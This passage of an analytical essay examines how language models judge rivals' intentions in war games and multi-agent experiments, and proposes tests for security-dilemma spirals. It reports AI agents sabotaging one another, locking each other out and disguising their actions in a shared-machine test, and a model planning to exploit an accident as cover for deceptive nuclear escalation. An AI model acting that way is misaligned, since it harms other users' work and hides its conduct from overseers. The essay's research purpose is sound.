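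Wu and Shi also checked whether the model's internal activity showed suspicion that its polite answers left out. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise each motive in texts that stated it outright. The probes found little sign of malice when the model judged the doctor, so its answers didn't seem to be hiding any. But the answers credited the doctor with more duty and concern for others than the probes detected. When Wu and Shi shifted the internal activity towards malice, the ratings of both selfish and malicious motives rose to human levels. A developer could therefore make a model more or less suspicious, at least on a question like this one.

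The finding is evidence against the idea that models see hostile intent in everything they read, although a whistleblower isn't a rival, and reporting fraud is easy to interpret charitably. It is less reassuring about conflict, because a single sentence was enough to change the model's answer, and a government's file on its rival will contain many such sentences.

A model's explanation of behavior can also depend on the identity of the people involved. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) examines how models explain people's successes and failures, and whether those explanations change when an observer of a particular race, religion or nationality is present. The changes were largest in bigger models and in explanations that appealed to circumstances, while explanations that appealed to effort or ability changed little. If this holds for rivals, models would be less stable in explaining the other side's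 arming by its situation, which is the explanation that keeps the peace in a security dilemma.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied language models that faced a rival. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, released it as a preprint in February 2026, before peer review. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises that lasted 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. One country, Alpha, had better technology and more warheads, while the other, Beta, had a much larger army. Payne drew inspiration from the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

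Both models went through the same stages every turn, without seeing what the other was choosing:

1. Reflection: the model assessed the situation, its own abilities and the rival's credibility.
2. Forecast: it predicted the rival's next action and gave its confidence.
3. Signal: it announced what it intended to do.
4. Action: it chose what to do, which could differ from the signal.

Afterwards each side could see what the other had announced and done. The separate stages let Payne compare what a model expected with what its rival did, which is rarely possible with the archives of a real crisis.

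The models picked their actions from a ladder of 30 options. Payne gave each option a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population centres. A return to pre-crisis positions was 0, all-out conventional war was 100, and the first actual use of a nuclear weapon was 450. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, not the numbers. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

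The table shows the accuracy of the forecasts. Bias is the actual action minus the predicted one, so a positive number means rivals were more aggressive than the model predicted.

| Model | Average size of error | Bias | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

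On average, Gemini overestimated aggression, as Jervis thinks statesmen usually do, while GPT-5.2 underestimated it and Claude's errors almost cancelled out. Payne reports that when the models guessed too low, GPT-5.2 missed by an average of 135 points, Claude by 172 and Gemini by 179. Together with the table, these figures imply that GPT-5.2 guessed too low about half the time and the other two about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 therefore underestimated aggression often but usually by a moderate amount, although 11 per cent of its forecasts were badly wrong.

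The averages need some caution because errors about nuclear moves dominate them. The rungs are unevenly spaced, and the whole range from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war covers 97 points, while the single step from a first nuclear strike to an attack on a base in the rival's homeland covers 125. The scores also don't measure how a model judges intentions. A model that predicts a nuclear strike gets the same score whether it attributes the strike to the rival's greed or fear.

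### Projection, and two spirals that a model recognised

Payne attributes part of GPT-5.2's optimism to projection, the assumption that others think the way it does. Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low. From nuclear signalling upward, it went further than it had announced in well over half of its moves. GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude showed "poor self-calibration", because Claude either failed to foresee how others would read it or could not control its own escalation. According to Payne, GPT-5.2 valued consistency and could not imagine a rival exceeding its signals on purpose.

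That goes further than his evidence. In another passage from a game against Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival was free to jump rungs whenever it suited it, which is roughly Payne's own view. Projection fits the direction of GPT-5.2's errors, since a cautious player that expects others to be cautious will forecast too low. But a forecaster that was cautious for any other reason would make the same errors.

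Claude correctly diagnosed a spiral in a game against Gemini. In the scenario, called First Strike Crisis, the players had intelligence that showed the opponent preparing a massive nuclear strike. Claude noticed significant gaps in this intelligence and began by returning to pre-crisis positions. On the fourth turn it wrote that both sides might be "misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning" and chose to de-escalate. Gemini de-escalated in response. Claude then gradually built up an advantage and won the game, so its accurate understanding of the security dilemma did not make it a security seeker.

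In a game against itself, Claude wrote on the fifth turn that both sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and that further escalation risked catastrophe. It then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes anyway, because backing down would show every rival in the world that pressure worked. This reasoning rests on an assumption Glaser finds in the deterrence model, that a retreat on one issue reveals weakness on all others. Claude did not have to infer this, because the scenario for the declining power included a warning that backing down would set off "a cascade of challenges globally".

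Claude recognized the spiral, which the frightened governments in Jervis's cases typically don't. Correcting Claude's view of the rival would have changed little, because its stated reason for escalating was what third parties would think.

### What an accident can show

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose an action at or above nuclear signalling, the program had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three rungs higher, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. The program told that model about the change, but its rival saw only the resulting action. There were 46 such accidents, spread across 18 of the 21 games.

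Payne concluded from the models' comments on their rivals' accidents that the models reproduce the fundamental attribution error. After one of Claude's accidents, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote of its rival's "consistent escalation bias". It attributed the move to Claude's character, but a random number had caused it.

Whether this was an error depends on what GPT-5.2 knew. Payne explains what a player learned about its own accidents, but he doesn't say whether players knew that a rival's move could be accidental. None of the scenario briefings he prints mentions the possibility. A player with no reason to suspect an accident could blame its rival's character without breaking Gilbert and Malone's rule, because it had no outside force to allow for.

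Even a player that knew about the accidents should often have blamed its rival. Suppose that a tenth of a rival's nuclear-level moves are accidents, and that every accident takes it beyond its signal. If it also exceeds its signals on purpose in 60 per cent of its other moves, which is roughly what Claude did at high levels, then the share of its excesses that are accidents is:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.1 / 0.64 ≈ 16 per cent

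Claude's record supported the suspicion that it exceeded its signals on purpose. But if a rival did this only 10 per cent of the time, accidents would account for 53 per cent of its excesses, so the right reading depends on the rival's record.

Payne's other example has the same weakness. After an accident, Gemini wrote that Claude had gone beyond its stated intent in four of the last five turns. With a 15 per cent chance of an accident each turn, accidents would occur in at least four of five turns about once in 450 five-turn runs. Gemini was right that most of these excesses were deliberate, even though one was an accident.

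A better argument for a bias is that a model that had suffered an accident knew accidents happened, so it could have worked out that its rival's surprising moves might be accidents too. Claude once planned to use its own accident as cover, noting that its rival didn't know the move had been unintended. If models regularly failed to consider that a rival's move might also be unintended, they would be repeating the mistake that Germany and the United States made over Samoa. A few quotations can't establish how often models failed in this way. A proper test would tell both players the accident rate, vary it between games and check whether their suspicions changed with it.

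Some press reports misinterpret the accidents. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* reports that actions escalated beyond what the models seemed to intend in 86 per cent of conflicts, and attributes this to "miscalculations". That figure is the share of games, 18 out of 21, in which the program changed an action at least once. The changes weren't miscalculations by the models, and the figure doesn't measure how often a rival misread the result. If each nuclear-level move has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, a game with 19 such moves has an 86 per cent chance of containing at least one. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* wrongly reports that no model chose all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the program had raised a lesser choice. Some of Payne's footnotes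 nevertheless record it as GPT-5.2's own decision.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the accidents could only make actions more aggressive and that Payne counts the results among the models' own actions. If the forecast scores also use these altered actions, accidents alone would raise the average bias by roughly 10 to 20 points, because the 46 accidents make up about 7 per cent of all moves and, from most starting points, a jump of one to three rungs adds between 130 and 270 points on average. Without the accidents, GPT-5.2's forecasts would still be optimistic, but less so, and Claude's would be slightly more suspicious than its score of −6 suggests.

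### How rivals exploited restraint

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, three to Claude and one to Gemini. It was restrained only by the standards of the tournament, since its average action in open-ended games was 78, close to the rung for a full-scale conventional assault, while the other two models averaged more than 180. Its rivals learned that it would not match their escalation. In one game, Claude used a nuclear weapon while GPT-5.2 was announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and Claude described this as the moment to break its rival's resolve.

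The second misperception that the deterrence model predicts, dismissing a warning that is finally serious, appeared in games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight deadline games against other models. In one of these games, against Gemini, it had repeatedly made threats that went further than its actions. On turn 18, it signalled a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and forecast another conventional move. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes on military targets, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war.

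Claude made the same mistake in a game that was due to end on turn 12. By turn 11 it held almost four of the five points of territory it needed for outright victory, and it took an earlier empty threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude noted that desperation could override its rival's inhibitions but forecast only a nuclear demonstration, whereas GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won the game.

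Claude and Gemini were too unsuspicious of GPT-5.2 because they attributed its restraint to its character, when that restraint depended on there being another turn. Attributing conduct to character makes a rival look more dangerous than it is if the conduct was a buildup, and less dangerous if it was restraint under conditions that are about to change. An AI system that observed a rival only in calm periods could make this mistake even with a long and accurate record of the rival's behavior.

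Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. He also acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of time pressure and scenario.

The rules also explain some of GPT-5.2's losses. Territory moved from the side that chose the less escalatory action to the side that chose the more escalatory one, in proportion to the gap between them. A rival that escalated purely from fear would have taken territory from GPT-5.2 just as quickly as a greedy one. Claude's written comments about its rival's weakness are therefore better evidence of exploitation than the score. GPT-5.2's one game against itself lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.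 Payne calls this a stalemate, but the result would have satisfied two security seekers.

No model made a concession in any game, so these results cover restraint and empty threats but don't show how a model would interpret a rival's concession.

### Hostility in the briefing

Payne told his players that their rivals were dangerous, so they did not have to infer it. In every game, he made one side the aggressor and told it to press for advantage. Alpha's intelligence assessment described Beta's leader as erratic, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. Beta's assessment described Alpha as an imperialist power whose leader was obsessed with credibility. In the First Strike Crisis scenario, Payne told players that failure to act first meant certain destruction. In Regime Survival, he told them that the opponent wanted to overthrow their government and install a puppet regime.

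Payne answers that every model played both sides, and that the three behaved very differently under identical briefings. This is good evidence that the differences come from the models themselves, but a hostile briefing could still have made all three more suspicious. Wu and Shi's grudge sentence shows how strongly a short cue can affect a model's judgement of motives, and Payne's briefings contain many such cues.

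A larger problem is that no player in the game was known to want only security. When a defender concluded that its rival wanted to take something, it was usually right, because the rival's instructions required the rival to do so. Payne could have made one side peaceful to see whether the other noticed, but he didn't. His results show how models forecast and exploit an opponent in a contest for territory, but they can't show how often a model mistakes a peaceful rival for an aggressive one.

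The sample is small too, as Payne acknowledges, and several of his comparisons rest on two or three games. His evidence about motives comes mostly from what the models wrote. He had them write their assessments before choosing their actions, so these aren't simply excuses made up afterwards. But Wu and Shi found that a model can report a stronger motive than its internal activity contains, so a model's account of a rival's fear or greed may not be what produced its decision.

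### A test that isolates a defensive buildup

None of these studies tests how a model judges the intentions of a rival that builds up its strength for protection, and no other published study that does so has come to light. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses a repeated security dilemma, but the only moves are to attack or do nothing, so there is no buildup to misread.

A researcher could run such a test without a war game. The researcher would script a rival that is either a security seeker or an expansionist, let it add computing power or running copies for several periods, and ask the model after each period how likely the rival is to be peaceful. The researcher would also ask how often a peaceful system in that position would build up. The second question matters more because its answer is the estimate that Jervis thinks governments get wrong. In the earlier example, the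 true figure was 0.8, and an observer that estimated 0.3 attacked far too soon.

A researcher could separate the possible causes by changing the model's role. If the model gave a figure of 0.8 as a neutral analyst or as the system that was building up, but 0.3 as that system's rival, the role would be causing the error. If it gave 0.3 in every role, the error would come from a mistaken general assumption about peaceful systems, which is probably easier to correct. The researcher could then keep the facts the same and describe the rival first as a government and then as an AI system, to test whether the model attributes hostile intent more readily to AI systems than to people.

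## Whether AI agents fall into spirals

A spiral requires two actors that each respond to what the other has just done. A model that misjudges its rival may do little harm if the rival does not escalate. Two systems can also end up fighting without judging each other at all, if each reacts to the other's last move.

### One error between two programs

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. Two programs that follow this rule cooperate forever if neither makes an error. Suppose a program occasionally makes the opposite move from the one the rule requires. The table shows what happens when program A makes two such errors (C is cooperation and D is defection).

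| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Program A** | C | C | D (error) | C | D | C | D | D (error) | D | D |
| **Program B** | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | D | D |

In round 4 B copies the error, in round 5 A copies B's defection, and the two then take turns defecting. After the error in round 8, both defect every round until another error breaks the pattern.

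If each move has probability *ε* of going wrong, the chance that a program cooperates in round *t* is ½ + ½(1 − 2*ε*)^*t*. With an error rate of 1 per cent, it is 68 per cent in round 50, 57 per cent in round 100 and 51 per cent in round 200. In the long run each program cooperates half the time and both cooperate in the same round only a quarter of the time, so they do no better than two players who toss coins. Making errors ten times rarer slows the decline about tenfold but doesn't change the long-run rate. Two programs that each made a thousand moves a second would play 200 rounds in a fifth of a second. If errors can only make a move more hostile, as the accidents in Payne's crisis games did, nothing restores cooperation and both programs eventually defect in every round.

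One repair is generous tit-for-tat, which cooperates with some probability *g* even after the other side has defected. With a 1 per cent error rate, two programs that forgive 10 per cent of defections cooperate about 92 per cent of the time, and two that forgive 30 per cent cooperate about 97 per cent of the time. But generosity is risky against an expansionist. If the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, a partner that always defects scores an average of 2 + 2*g* per round, compared with 3 for cooperating, so it does better by defecting if more than half of its defections are forgiven.

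Contrite tit-for-tat gives an exploiter less to gain than generosity does. A program that detects its own mistaken defection accepts one retaliation without retaliating in turn. In the table, B would still defect in round 4, but A would cooperate in round 5, and so would B because it copies A's move from round 4. The mistake would disrupt mutual cooperation for two rounds. But contrition only works if the program at fault can detect its error. Suppose that A cooperates and B misreads the move as a defection. B retaliates, A retaliates in turn because it has made no mistake, and the alternating defections begin. The spiral model is about this kind of error, in which one side misreads a harmless move, so generosity is the more useful remedy.

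### A game that stops at the first attack

Language models can both copy a rival and reason about it. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Maxim Chupilkin, a political scientist at Oxford, tested how they use that ability. Two copies of a model chose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. The game ended as soon as either attacked, or after ten periods, but the agents did not know how many periods there would be. The prompt ranked the outcomes from best to worst without giving them numbers: attacking a peaceful rival, mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked.

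In three other versions, Chupilkin added a third agent, told two agents that there would be exactly ten periods, or let two agents post public messages. Each of four models played each of the four versions 20 times, for 320 games in all. The table shows the share of games that ended in war, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages | All games |
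|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 96.3% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 32.5% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% | 72.2% |

Chupilkin notes that these differences match established theory, which holds that more actors make peace harder, a known end undermines cooperation, and communication helps. The pattern is consistent across models, but it isn't evidence of spirals. In 51 of the 52 baseline games that ended in war, the attack came in the first period, before either agent had seen the other make a move it could misread. Because the first attack ended the game, no agent could respond to it, so the back-and-forth between the two tit-for-tat programs could not occur.

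The copies seem to decide separately whether to attack. If each copy of a model attacked in the first period with a fixed probability, regardless of its partner, the baseline war rates would imply about 26 games with one attacker and 26 with two. Chupilkin counted 25 and 27. On the same assumption, adding a third agent would raise the overall war rate to about 71 per cent, because one more agent might attack. That accounts for roughly a third of the observed increase, and Sonnet's change of behaviour accounts for most of the rest.

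An agent that attacks in the first period may be pre-empting an attack it fears or exploiting a rival it expects to be peaceful. The prompt uses the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, which reward both. In the game with three agents, GPT-5 gave both reasons, writing that an attack would bring its best outcome if the others did nothing and avoid its worst if they attacked. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi compared how often people attacked when their rival could attack and when it could not. The same comparison would help to separate the two motives in models, because a model that attacked just as often when its rival could not attack would not be acting from fear.

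According to Chupilkin's description of the design, agents could read one another's messages only after the first period, yet 33 of the 34 wars in the version with messages began in the first. So nothing the agents read can explain why that version had less war. Perhaps the models were more peaceful because they knew they could communicate, or because the prompt mentioned communication. Among games that reached the second period, war was rare both with messages (1 of 47) and without them (1 of 29).

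The effect of the known end can also be explained another way. Several agents reasoned backwards from the tenth period, in which attacking is always better, and concluded that they should attack in the first. That follows if only the final outcome counts, but payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 might instead add up over the periods. In that case, with two periods left, attacking a peaceful rival brings 4 and ends the game, while holding brings 3 now and 2 in the final period, when both attack. Because holding brings a total of 5, the game is a stag hunt, and an agent should hold if its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to hold.

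The baseline prompt that Chupilkin prints doesn't specify whether payoffs accumulate. Sonnet evidently assumed that they did, because it described an attack as giving up a stream of second-best outcomes for a single best one. GPT-5 looked for the choice that avoided the worst payoff. The large gap between the two models may therefore come from how they interpreted the rules as well as how much they trusted a rival.

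### Arms races among eight simulated nations

An older experiment came closer to the pattern the spiral model describes, because its agents could arm and then watch one another's reactions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model govern eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day the agents chose from 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model summarised the consequences. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow people's preferences. All five are now several generations old.

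All five models escalated to some extent, and most did so even in a neutral scenario with no conflict at the start. The nations tended to fall into arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons, and the models sometimes justified violence by the need to deter others or strike first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. It also cites Xu and colleagues, who got similar results from 12 later models in 2025 and found that better reasoning did not remove the danger.

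An arms race between simulated nations may not be a spiral. Rivera and colleagues wrote some nations as revisionist, meaning that they wanted to change the world order, and included a description of every nation in every agent's prompt. An agent that armed against a revisionist nation had been given its aims and may have judged the threat correctly.

A rising level of arms also doesn't show that nations are reacting to each other. In Richardson's equations, a nation with a large grievance can reach the same level of arms as one that reacts strongly to its rivals. A researcher could tell the two causes apart by replacing seven of the eight nations with scripted neighbours that never arm. If the remaining nation still built up its forces, the cause would be its own instructions or habits.

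### How easily escalation falls

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral scenario with a small open model, Mistral-7B, and tried to make it less aggressive using methods available to any user. Each action had a score, from −2 (a de-escalatory step, such as opening peace talks) to 60 (nuclear escalation). The table shows the average score per nation over ten runs.

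| Version | Average escalation score | Change from the default |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| About 50 words on how escalation works | Not stated | −8% |
| Request to weigh objectives against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Request to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At high temperatures a model picks unlikely words more often, and so presumably unlikely actions too. Because the escalation scale runs much further above zero than below it, random actions raise the average score. Some of the apparent aggression may therefore have been noise. In a game where seven other nations respond to each action, noise can have lasting effects, as it does between two tit-for-tat programs.

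The 50 words on escalation are the part most relevant to the security dilemma. They warn that adversaries may see offensive capabilities as a threat and may misinterpret the model's actions. Jervis's statesmen overlook exactly this, yet adding the warning lowered the score by less than a point. Asking the model to write down a strategy for de-escalation lowered the score by more than half. In this one case, the model's goal mattered much more than whether its instructions mentioned the security dilemma.

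On the last day of the game, the lowest temperature and the de-escalation request each reduced the score by about 40 per cent. The request also eliminated nuclear actions, whereas the default version had produced about six of them in ten runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature.

That is more than their results support. They acknowledge that they tested one model and did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. A nation that de-escalates against an expansionist will score well until it loses its territory, and GPT-5.2's losses in Payne's open-ended games show how a rival can learn to exploit a model's restraint. The experiment shows that a user can easily reduce escalation, but whether the user should do so depends on the rival.

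### Do the games create the escalation?

Wargame designers have begun to ask whether the results of these studies come from the models or from the design of the games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The models set their own agendas and described their moves freely. There were some nuclear demonstrations but no war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided escalation, this time without demonstrations. In a third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

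In security dilemma terms, the second version increased one side's capabilities, and the third gave that side an expansionist goal. Only the third version led to nuclear war. If this result held up, it would count against the idea that models spiral whenever a rival gains strength. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot identify the cause. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. His players had goals and chose from a menu of actions.

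Researchers have offered three competing explanations for the tendency to escalate. Payne attributes it to the models themselves. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, blame training text that contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson suspect the goals that researchers write into their games, which would mean that the earlier studies measured the effects of their own set-up. They propose a test that uses one version of one model and one scenario, and varies only whether the players have goals and whether they choose from a menu. They estimate that it would take a few hundred runs.

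More runs of the same game would not settle the question. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher weighing meat with a thumb on the scale, where a hundred weighings give a very precise but wrong answer. A model's memory of history can also distort a game. When League and Dawson had models play Napoleonic wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game. A scenario that resembles the July crisis of 1914 or the Cuban missile crisis may likewise show how well a model remembers history. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed a model's decisions. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) objects that Payne's scenarios were too extreme for his findings to apply to the real world.

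Rivera and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that their prompts probably affected the results, but they expect that anyone who uses a model in a real crisis will also give it goals and a history. This is a good reply for agents that act for governments. A general who tells an agent to win a border dispute has built League and Dawson's third version, and it hardly matters to the other side whether the model or the instruction caused the agent's behavior. The reply is weaker on whether two systems that want only security would frighten each other into war, because a system told to win doesn't want only security.

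If people escalate less than models in the same game, the game can't fully explain the models' escalation. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Lamparth and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. They found that models can be more aggressive than the experts and are significantly affected by changes in the scenario. Both the models and the games seem to contribute to escalation, although the models tested are now old.

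### Agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that produced a real misreading between agents. Three copies of a Claude model had to rewrite the same software, which ran on a shared machine. Each was told to use a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in actual use and ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

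With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage everyone else's. They locked one another out and shut down one another's programs, and some disguised what they were doing.

The agents began with an attribution error. Each lost work because another agent was following its own instructions, and assumed the obstruction was deliberate. Once they began to retaliate, it was. Defence was also hard to distinguish from attack, because an agent could keep its own version running only by removing another agent's. The beginning of these conflicts fits Van Evera's third type of spiral well, in which a state injures another's interests without realising it.

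But only one language could win. Like the United States and Japan in 1941, the agents had a real conflict of interest before anyone misread anything, so they were not security seekers with compatible goals. All the agents were also copies of models from one company, and Anthropic reports that they assumed hostility but did not measure how strongly they held that assumption or when it changed.

Mythos 5, the most capable model in the test, reached a truce in 98 per cent of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended when one agent shut out the others by force, or were still unsettled when time ran out. In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents realised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile to them. They apologised, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to decide. Correcting the attribution error helped here, but in one of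 Payne's games Claude recognised a spiral and escalated anyway because of its reputation with third parties. The programming agents had no such audience.

Anthropic notes that its Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict, so greater capability did not simply make the agents more peaceful. An agent that has already secured its position can safely be generous, much as Britain could ignore small disturbances on the Continent after 1815. Agents of equal strength, each still exposed to the others, might not stop as readily.

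In this experiment, copies of one model did not predict one another well enough to avoid a spiral, at least at first, although it has been suggested that they might. In another of Anthropic's tests, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time. Similar agents may be easy for one another to predict, but if they all become afraid at once, predicting that fear only makes pre-emption more tempting.

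In the software conflict, as in most everyday uses, the agents had an authority above them, so they could end a fight by asking for a human. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, found that such authority matters even without sabotage. They had agents for different users share things such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four settings, results were worse than when one agent served everyone, and some agents overrode other users' requests. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when agents shared a budget, but two hostile armies could not appoint a common leader for their agents.

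### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have had two AI agents that both want only security watch each other build up and state their beliefs as they go. Chupilkin's agents could not build anything, Rivera's experiment included openly revisionist agents, Payne told one side to press for advantage, and Anthropic's agents had incompatible orders.

Such an experiment could use the stag-hunt payoffs from the earlier example, in which mutual restraint is worth 4 and striking a peaceful rival only 3. An agent with those payoffs is a security seeker by construction. Each agent would learn that its rival is probably of the same kind but may be an expansionist, and some games would include a real expansionist so that this was true. In each period:

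1. Each agent states how likely its rival is to be a security seeker, how likely the rival is to strike, and how the rival would answer the same questions about it.
2. Each agent decides whether to build up. More running copies would protect it against a strike and also make its own strike more effective.
3. Each sees what the other built and then holds or strikes.

A strike in the first period would be pre-emption or exploitation, as in Chupilkin's games. In a spiral, which would take longer, the researcher would see an agent's trust fall after its rival builds up, the agent build up more as its trust falls, and the rival then do the same. The researcher could use Bayes' rule to calculate how far trust should have fallen, based on a count of how often security seekers build up. If the agents' trust fell further than that, they would be making the mistake Jervis describes. If it fell by the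 right amount and they still struck, they would be in the kind of spiral Kydd describes, which can happen without a mistake.

The researcher could hide the buildups in some games to test whether the agents are reacting to each other at all. In other games, the researcher could let the agents build something purely defensive, such as stronger access controls, to test whether ambiguity is the problem. In a third variation, the researcher would occasionally report a buildup that had not happened, and tell both agents how often this occurs. Generous agents should recover from these false reports, unlike suspicious ones.

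The agents should come from different developers in some games and be copies of one model in others. About 80 games of each version, the number Chupilkin ran, would be enough to reliably distinguish a strike rate of 20 per cent from one of 40 per cent. Half the games should leave out the questions about beliefs, because in Elbaum and Panter's experiment, asking the model to reflect was enough to change what it did.

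## How a system could show that its intentions are peaceful

An actor that reassures its rival may be exploited, as GPT-5.2 was in Payne's games, but standing firm may cause a needless spiral. By the rule given at the start, reassurance is better when *pS* exceeds (1 − *p*)*E*, where *p* is the probability that the rival is a security seeker, *S* is the loss from a needless spiral and *E* is the loss from exploitation.

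Suppose an actor believes that its rival is a security seeker with probability *p* = 0.7. Standing firm against a security seeker would bring a loss of *S* = 20, and reassuring an expansionist would bring a loss of *E* = 60. The expected loss is 14 from standing firm and 18 from reassurance, so the actor should stand firm even though its rival is probably peaceful. Now suppose the rival does something that 80 per cent of security seekers would do in its place, but only 20 per cent of expansionists. By Bayes' rule, *p* rises to 0.90. The expected loss is now 18 from standing firm and only 6 from reassurance, so the actor should reassure. If the rival did nothing, *p* would fall to 0.37, even if the rival were a security seeker.

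The actor can also make reassurance the better choice without learning anything about its rival. If it kept backups that reduced *E* from 60 to 40, reassurance would have an expected loss of 12 at the original *p* of 0.7.

Words alone rarely raise *p* much, because an expansionist can say the same things. Chupilkin's games with messages had less war, but nothing the agents read can explain why.

### What an expansionist would not imitate

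A costly signal works only if a security seeker would lose less by sending it than it would gain from being trusted, while an expansionist would lose more than it would gain. A large sacrifice alone isn't enough. Suppose trust is worth 5 to a security seeker and 8 to an expansionist, which could also use it to prepare a surprise attack. If both had to destroy chips worth 6 to earn trust, only the expansionist would do it. If they instead had to hand their attack tools to a third party, the security seeker might lose 2, since it had no plans for them, and the expansionist 10, so only the security seeker would do it.

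A system that signals peaceful intentions often risks letting the other side take advantage of it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players are. A two-round game shows why. A share *f* of the stakes depends on the first round and the rest on the second. Security seekers have the stag-hunt payoffs used earlier (4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating alone). Expansionists have the same payoffs, except that they get 4 for defecting alone and 3 for mutual cooperation. In the second round, a security seeker cooperates only if both sides cooperated in the first, and an expansionist always defects.

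| First move | Total against a security seeker | Total against an expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| **A security seeker cooperates** | 4 | 2 − *f* |
| **A security seeker defects** | 2 + *f* | 2 |
| **An expansionist cooperates, to exploit later** | 4 − *f* | 2 − *f* |
| **An expansionist defects** | 2 + 2*f* | 2 |

Let *t* be the probability that the other side is a security seeker. Averaging across each row, a security seeker should cooperate first if *f* is at most 2*t*, and an expansionist gains nothing by pretending if *f* is at least 2*t*/(1 + 2*t*). When *t* is 0.3, the first step must put between 37.5 and 60 per cent of the stakes at risk, because an expansionist would imitate a smaller step and a security seeker would not risk a larger one. If the two sides had to settle everything in one round, *t* would have to be at least 0.5. Dividing the game lets much more distrustful actors cooperate.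 When *t* is 0.1, for example, a first step of 17 to 20 per cent would work.

The range of first steps that separate security seekers from expansionists can disappear if security seekers are fragile. Suppose that cooperating alone is worth −7 to a security seeker, as it was to the starving hunter, but still 1 to an expansionist. When *t* is 0.3, a security seeker can risk only 9 per cent of the stakes, but an expansionist would imitate any first step that risks less than 37.5 per cent, so no first step can separate them. For this reason, an AI system that runs in one vulnerable data centre may be unable to prove that it is peaceful, even if it is.

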